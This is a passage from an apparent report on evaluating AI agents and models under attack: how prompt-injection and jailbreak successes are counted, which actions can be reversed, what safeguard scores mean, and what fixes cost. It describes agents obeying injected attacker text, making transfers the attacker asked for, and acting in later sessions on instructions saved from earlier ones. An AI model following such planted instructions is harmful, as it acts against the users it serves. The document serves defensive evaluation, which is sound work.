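*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 36 AgentDojo tasks. The agent came across the attacker's text in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs. In the rest it never opened the poisoned message, so those runs don't show how it would have responded. The agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 186 runs, which is 7% of all attacked runs and 17% of those in which it saw the text. The lower rate is useful for assessing the whole workflow, and the higher one for assessing an attacker who can get the text read.

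An agent may also seem safe because it can't do much. Without an attack, these models completed between 1 and 11 of the 12 Slack tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a related problem. No attack succeeded under its default prompt, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The study therefore added a prompt that encouraged the agent to act. It also counted attempts with wrong details, such as a transfer to a mistyped account, because they show that the agent obeyed the attacker even though the attack didn't achieve its goal.

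The evaluator can also change the task by accident. A note in an invoice telling the agent to pay someone else leaves the right payee unchanged, but replacing the payee's name in the trusted record gives the agent a different task. Shahriyar and colleagues tested the common shortcut of accepting any edit that keeps the text similar to the original. Under this rule, attacks on the model Mistral seemed to succeed on all 64 tasks in a separate test. On 38 of them, every successful edit had changed the task itself, so removing those edits left 26 tasks with a successful attack. The rule had also rejected more than half of the valid hostile notes, and including them raised the count to 48.

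These are models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates don't carry over to current commercial agents. The counting problems do.

Newer benchmarks avoid some errors in counting successful attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) runs every task with and without each attack and inspects the live system before shutting it down. It does not count an agent as compromised merely for noticing or quoting the attacker's text. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) counts an attack only if there is evidence that the attacker's text caused the harmful result. In a final review, human reviewers rejected as invalid 14 successes recorded against the coding agent Claude Code and 15 against Codex.

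### Harm that the final state doesn't show

An agent might make a folder public, then private again before the run ends. The final state would look safe, although outsiders could have copied the files in between. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore check for forbidden events after every step the agent takes in their training tasks for computer-use agents, and they count the whole run as unsafe if one occurs.

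The best agent in one study completed 54.17% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and avoided harm in 64.30% of the attacks in another benchmark, OS-BLIND. The study combines these figures into a score of 58.80%, their harmonic mean. Because the two figures come from different tasks, the score doesn't measure the share of work the agent completed safely. To measure that, the evaluator has to check completion and harm in the same runs.

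Other harm appears after the run. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) presents 486 cases in which an agent saves the attacker's text during one session and acts on it in a later one. The test ends the first session, deletes the conversation but keeps the files, and starts a new one. An evaluator who scored only the first session might record no harm.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

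Deleting an agent's conversation does not restore a file the agent deleted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back, from its changes to the world. Few researchers have worked on undoing those changes, which is the harder problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works. It notes that well-known benchmarks check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could reverse a wrong one.

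Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a calendar |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file with a backup |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable result | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
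| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access an account |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Sending private data to a stranger |

Two agents with the same attack success rate can cause very different harm. Suppose 20 attacks succeed against each agent. If each attack makes the first agent place an order that costs $15 to cancel, the loss is $300 and some staff time. If each attack makes the second agent disclose a customer's medical record, no payment can undo the disclosure.

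Classifying an action takes judgement, and people may disagree. One of the two authors reviewed a sample from their list of 536 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and his ratings matched the list for 75 of 148. Many of the differences were about whether outsiders might have seen the change. Actions that seem only to read can also disclose information, because a request to an outside website can carry data. Of 29 recorded attacks that the authors could trace to a particular action, a rule requiring approval before anything is written would have covered 18. Extending the rule to such web requests would have covered all 29.

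The experiments also show why an undo command needs its own test. In one, a program edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the program's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes preserved the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row added afterwards. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the starting state would have indicated a perfect recovery.

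The experiments used small files and never had two people writing at the same moment. In a shared system, the evaluator should let ordinary work continue for a realistic period after the attack before undoing it. The evaluator should then check whether the harmful change is gone, whether everyone's later work survived, what the repair cost and how long it took. Simulated accounts aren't enough to measure all of this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that environments imitated by a language model cannot reproduce every effect on the outside world, and the same is true of simulated accounts. A test account will show that an email went out, but the evaluator still has to estimate what its recipient would do with it.

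## Deciding what the results support and what to fix

After the tests, someone has to decide whether to release the system, restrict what it may do or change it. A bank that has measured its loss under attack still needs to estimate how often attacks will occur and what each fix would cost.

### Successful attacks and better scores

One successful attack proves that harm is possible, but a better safeguard score doesn't prove that little harm remains, because untested attacks may still work (Wu, Zhang and Yu, September 2026).

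The first half of the argument needs a valid success, meaning that the attacker stayed within the stated access and budget and the same case ended without harm in the control run. Reviewers for *Blocking at the Boundary* threw out 29 recorded successes as invalid. Even a valid success doesn't show how often the attack would work or what it would cost. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of output filters, acknowledges the same about its proof that errors are unavoidable. Measurements can therefore matter greatly to a decision even when perfect protection is impossible.

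*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows that a better score can be hard to interpret. The study tested safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers it should refuse. With no safeguard, the main attack succeeded in 74% of attempts (95% interval: 69% to 79%). A guard model, which screens the text separately, cut this to 3%. With five of the six other safeguards, the rate stayed within the 95% interval for no safeguard.

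The five safeguards may still have some effect, since the evaluation could have missed a reduction of a few points in attack success. The defended versions also faced more attack effort, because those attacks started from the results of the undefended attack and then searched further. The grading model refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and counting each refusal as a failed attack would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points per safeguard.

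The guard model's 3% attack success rate is a large improvement, but its value depends on how many times an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, 100 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that results depend on the attacker's budget for this reason, and that the published evidence cannot support a general ranking of defences because researchers tested them with different attacker budgets and access.

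A safeguard that attackers can get past may still be worthwhile if it slows them down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how long attackers take to get past the safeguards. In its main test, testers learn when an account would have been banned but can keep using it, because waiting for new accounts would waste their time and make the results noisier. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account, and that time is added for each ban. At a 3% success rate, an attacker needs about 33 attempts on average. If every tenth attempt led to a ban and each new account took four hours to get, bans would add roughly 12 hours per success. This delay would deter a casual thief more than an organised group with a stock of accounts.

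Some methods offer a statistical guarantee instead of a score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) chooses instructions that let a guard model pass as many honest requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a set limit. An operator can rely on the guarantee for attacks like those in the sample, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or inputs that change over time.

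### Whether to release, restrict or change

The evidence should match the claim behind the decision. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) proposes a ladder that links each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it can support. Three of its levels apply readily to decision pipelines.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
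| Selected demonstrations | The effect can occur in the cases shown | The malicious PDF that Gmail delivered |
| Repeatable tests of a working system, with versions, budgets and logs | How the system performs on the sampled cases | Attacks on agents in AgentDojo |
| Real users, with costs and incident records | Benefit and risk in that deployment | A bank's pilot, followed until its fraud claims are settled |

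No level of evaluation replaces the others. A large benchmark may compare two systems more precisely than a small pilot, and a pilot that nobody attacks provides no evidence about attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* adds that the evidence needed depends on the decision-maker's position. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on itself before committing. A regulator usually can't, so it needs either public, comparable evidence in advance or a reversible deployment.

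Suppose a bank will accept at most $300,000 of attack loss a year. Its tests give an estimate of $200,000, with a 95% interval from $120,000 to $400,000. The estimate is below the limit, but the interval extends above it, so the results don't yet support an unrestricted release. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't measure the loss from attacks outside the test.

A restriction can cover those attacks as well. If the bank lets a new account send at most $200 a day, no attack on the fraud model can take more than that from the account in a day. This holds whether or not the evaluator has listed the attack, as long as code outside the model enforces the limit every time. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), which scores the safeguards of software agents that trade options, gives an order check the better rating only if it applies to every order in every documented configuration.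 A check that the agent can clear, or that is off by default, gets a lower rating. Gmail's Security Sandbox would lose credit under this rule, since administrators have to turn it on.

Before changing a system, the evaluator should work out which part provides the protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested safeguards for biology assistants. Two configurations seemed to separate hazardous requests from legitimate ones well, but the model provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points of that separation, while the two controls added later contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points. A company that credited the later controls might have kept paying for them, or moved them to another provider and lost the protection. Both configurations also refused too many legitimate requests, with upper bounds on the refusal rate of 51.8% and 40.9% against a limit of 20%.

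### The case against robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should respond to a successful attack with other measures before trying to make the model harder to fool. Robust models cost more to train and usually make more errors on ordinary inputs, and those errors hurt the company even if no one attacks.

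Their model of the trade-off is simple. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and an error under attack costs *cₐ*. Every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on ordinary ones. The two models cost the same when

*cₐ* × *p* × (*A* − *z*) = *cₙ* × (1 − *p*) × *z*

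The left side is the attack loss that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the loss from its additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacked, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Training costs make the robust version even harder to justify. Suppose it costs an extra $200,000 a year, makes a million predictions in that time and loses half a percentage point of accuracy. With attacks still at 1%, it avoids a net 4,500 errors, so it pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about $44.

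In the image classifiers of Eykholt and colleagues, training on attacked images lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10 points and raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks by about 49 points. When all errors count equally, the robust version makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than 17.5% of the inputs, a share that few operators outside security come close to facing.

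Raff and colleagues recommend several measures outside the model. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the service, so that getting access takes more effort than fooling the model. It can add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. It can guard against poisoning by attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, which reveals later changes to either. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate *p*.

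Some of Raff and colleagues' case studies show how the surrounding system can defeat an attack. One published attack uses a printed patch on a hat to hide its wearer from face recognition. A person could crop the patch out of the image, and anyone who saw it would have reason to look more closely. In the case of Cylance, an antivirus company, the surrounding system did not stop the attack. Outsiders worked out which text made the company's detector treat a file as harmless and added that text to malware. The product ran on customers' computers, where anyone could study it, and Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable answers. In their eight cases, robust models helped most when attackers could take apart a model on users' devices or when an earlier break-in had exposed the model's details.

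### Where that argument weakens

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. An error under attack can cost a bank more than an ordinary one, because a customer may repay a loan approved by mistake, while a thief may have moved the money abroad. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model in the first example needs an accuracy of only about 86%. If it costs 100 times as much, 47% is enough. For Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers, a cost ratio of ten lowers the break-even share of attacks from 17.5% to about 2%.

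The argument also depends on attacks being rare or difficult. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They call evasion by an attacker with full knowledge of the model impractical, but Gmail was using a model that anyone could download, so an attacker could get that knowledge without a break-in. Birur and colleagues later forced decisions from commercial and open models for less than a cent of computing per decision. When attacks are that cheap, *p* can rise quickly after the first success, so last year's rate is a poor basis for next year's budget.

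Random checks can put an upper limit on *p*, but that limit may still allow large losses. If 1,000 checked payments contain no attack, the bound for zero failures puts the rate below about 0.3%. For the bank with 10,000 payments, this allows up to about 30 attacked payments, worth $150,000 at $5,000 each. The limit also assumes that the people checking would recognise an attack.

Refunds and repairs are less useful when harm is irreversible, but preventing that harm doesn't always require a robust model. An agent can't take back a medical record it has sent to a stranger, but an approval rule like the one Waghmare and Sufi examined could have stopped the agent from sending it. The case for a robust model is strongest when nothing else can act between the prediction and the harm. For example, if a car fails to detect a pedestrian a few metres ahead, there is no time for a person to intervene.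 Even then, a second sensor might help more than further training, so the evaluator should test both.

When the model does need protection, there are alternatives to robust training. Gmail scrambled the model's input with a secret key, with little loss of speed or accuracy. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* gives a theoretical reason to consider access controls. If a service judges users by information that an attacker can copy, such as a stated reason for a request, it can't help honest users without also giving attackers some minimum amount of help. A trusted credential, which is harder to copy, can reduce that minimum.

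### A worked comparison of two fixes

The figures in this example are invented. A bank expects ten attacks a year, each costing $50,000. Hardening its fraud model would cost $200,000 a year and reduce the annual loss from $500,000 to $350,000. Holding suspicious payments longer would cost $80,000 a year, including the cost to honest customers, and reduce the loss to $150,000.

The total is therefore $550,000 with hardening and $230,000 with the delay. Hardening costs more than doing nothing, even though it would improve the model's accuracy under attack. The delay would not change that accuracy.

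The next table varies the number of attacks and keeps the loss per attack fixed. The last column assumes that the delay still removes 70% of the loss that remains after hardening.

| Attacks a year | No fix | Harden the model | Delay payments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 | $270,000 | $110,000 | $301,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $550,000 | $230,000 | $385,000 |
| 50 | $2,500,000 | $1,950,000 | $830,000 | $805,000 |

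The delay is worth its cost if the bank faces at least three attacks a year. Hardening alone is better than no fix at 14 or more attacks a year, but it is never better than the delay, because it costs more and prevents less. Adding hardening to the delay is worth the extra cost at 45 or more attacks a year, provided the delay still removes 70% of the loss that remains after hardening. If the delay removes less than that, the threshold is higher. If the delay alone would prevent all the losses that hardening prevents, adding hardening has no benefit, however frequent the attacks. Testing the two together would show how much of the remaining loss the delay removes.

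At ten attacks a year, the bank doesn't need a precise loss estimate to choose between the delay and hardening. The delay is cheaper unless the loss under it exceeds $470,000, more than three times the estimate. The bank's time would be better spent checking whether analysts stop frauds during the extra delay and whether thieves can avoid triggering it.

Each fix may also change how often attackers try. If the delay makes theft unprofitable, thieves may leave, while a successful attack may attract others. The evaluator should therefore show the totals for a range of attack frequencies. If a single attack could ruin the bank, expected annual cost is the wrong basis for the choice, and the bank should first rule out any fix that leaves that loss possible.

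### What the methods and the law ask for

The common risk-assessment methods don't require anyone to measure such losses. An organisation can complete the attack graphs or the *FRAME* questionnaire described earlier without running its system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the reliable use of audit results in risk decisions as a question for further research, which suggests that no procedure was yet generally accepted.

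Guidance on testing defences calls for more evidence, but mostly about whether attacks succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for testing with attacks held back during development, to show whether the defence works beyond the examples developers used, and with an adaptive attack, to show whether they have merely moved the weakness. Neither test requires measuring money lost or patients delayed. The top level of the evidence ladder includes costs and incident records, but it is a non-binding proposal from a survey. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still bypass the safeguards of general-purpose systems at a high rate and that some safeguards have much less real-world evidence behind them than others.

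Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoning and evasion. For systems that keep learning after release, they must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs.

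Under the article, security measures should suit the circumstances and the risks, and backup and fail-safe plans are mentioned as ways to achieve robustness. The article doesn't require a robust model in the machine-learning sense, set a maximum attack success rate, or require figures for the loss under attack or the outcome recovery time. Article 9 comes closer, because providers must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance for the system's purpose. A provider could choose an outcome as its metric, but the Act doesn't require this.

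These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Annex III includes models that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 will therefore generally cover a lender's default model but not a bank's payment-fraud model.

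### What a credible report must disclose

Since the law leaves so much open, readers depend on what evaluators choose to publish. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, has a useful convention for gaps. If nobody has tested a safeguard against a particular attack, it records the pair as "not evaluated" instead of guessing how well the safeguard would work. A credible report should disclose:

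- the decision it is meant to inform, and any limit on acceptable harm that the evaluator set before the test
- the system boundary, with the version and settings of every component, and an assumption for each step left out
- which safeguards are optional, off by default or removable by the system itself
- the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and time, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence
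- how the evaluator chose the cases and the attack, and whether the final measurements used separate cases
- the losses in all four arms, including the cost of the defence when nobody attacks
- the number of independent runs, with uncertainty ranges and the upper bound wherever there were no failures
- each attack success rate with its denominator, and whether success means a model error or an outcome
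- how the evaluator counted invalid runs, ungraded answers and attacks that never reached the model
- the cost table, who chose it and which plausible prices would change the ranking
- when the model and the outcome recovered, when observation stopped and what nobody could reverse
- how often review caught attacked cases, and at what workload
- what each fix costs at several attack frequencies, compared with doing nothing
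- every combination of attack and safeguard that nobody tested
- who paid for the evaluation, and which data, code and logs outsiders can check
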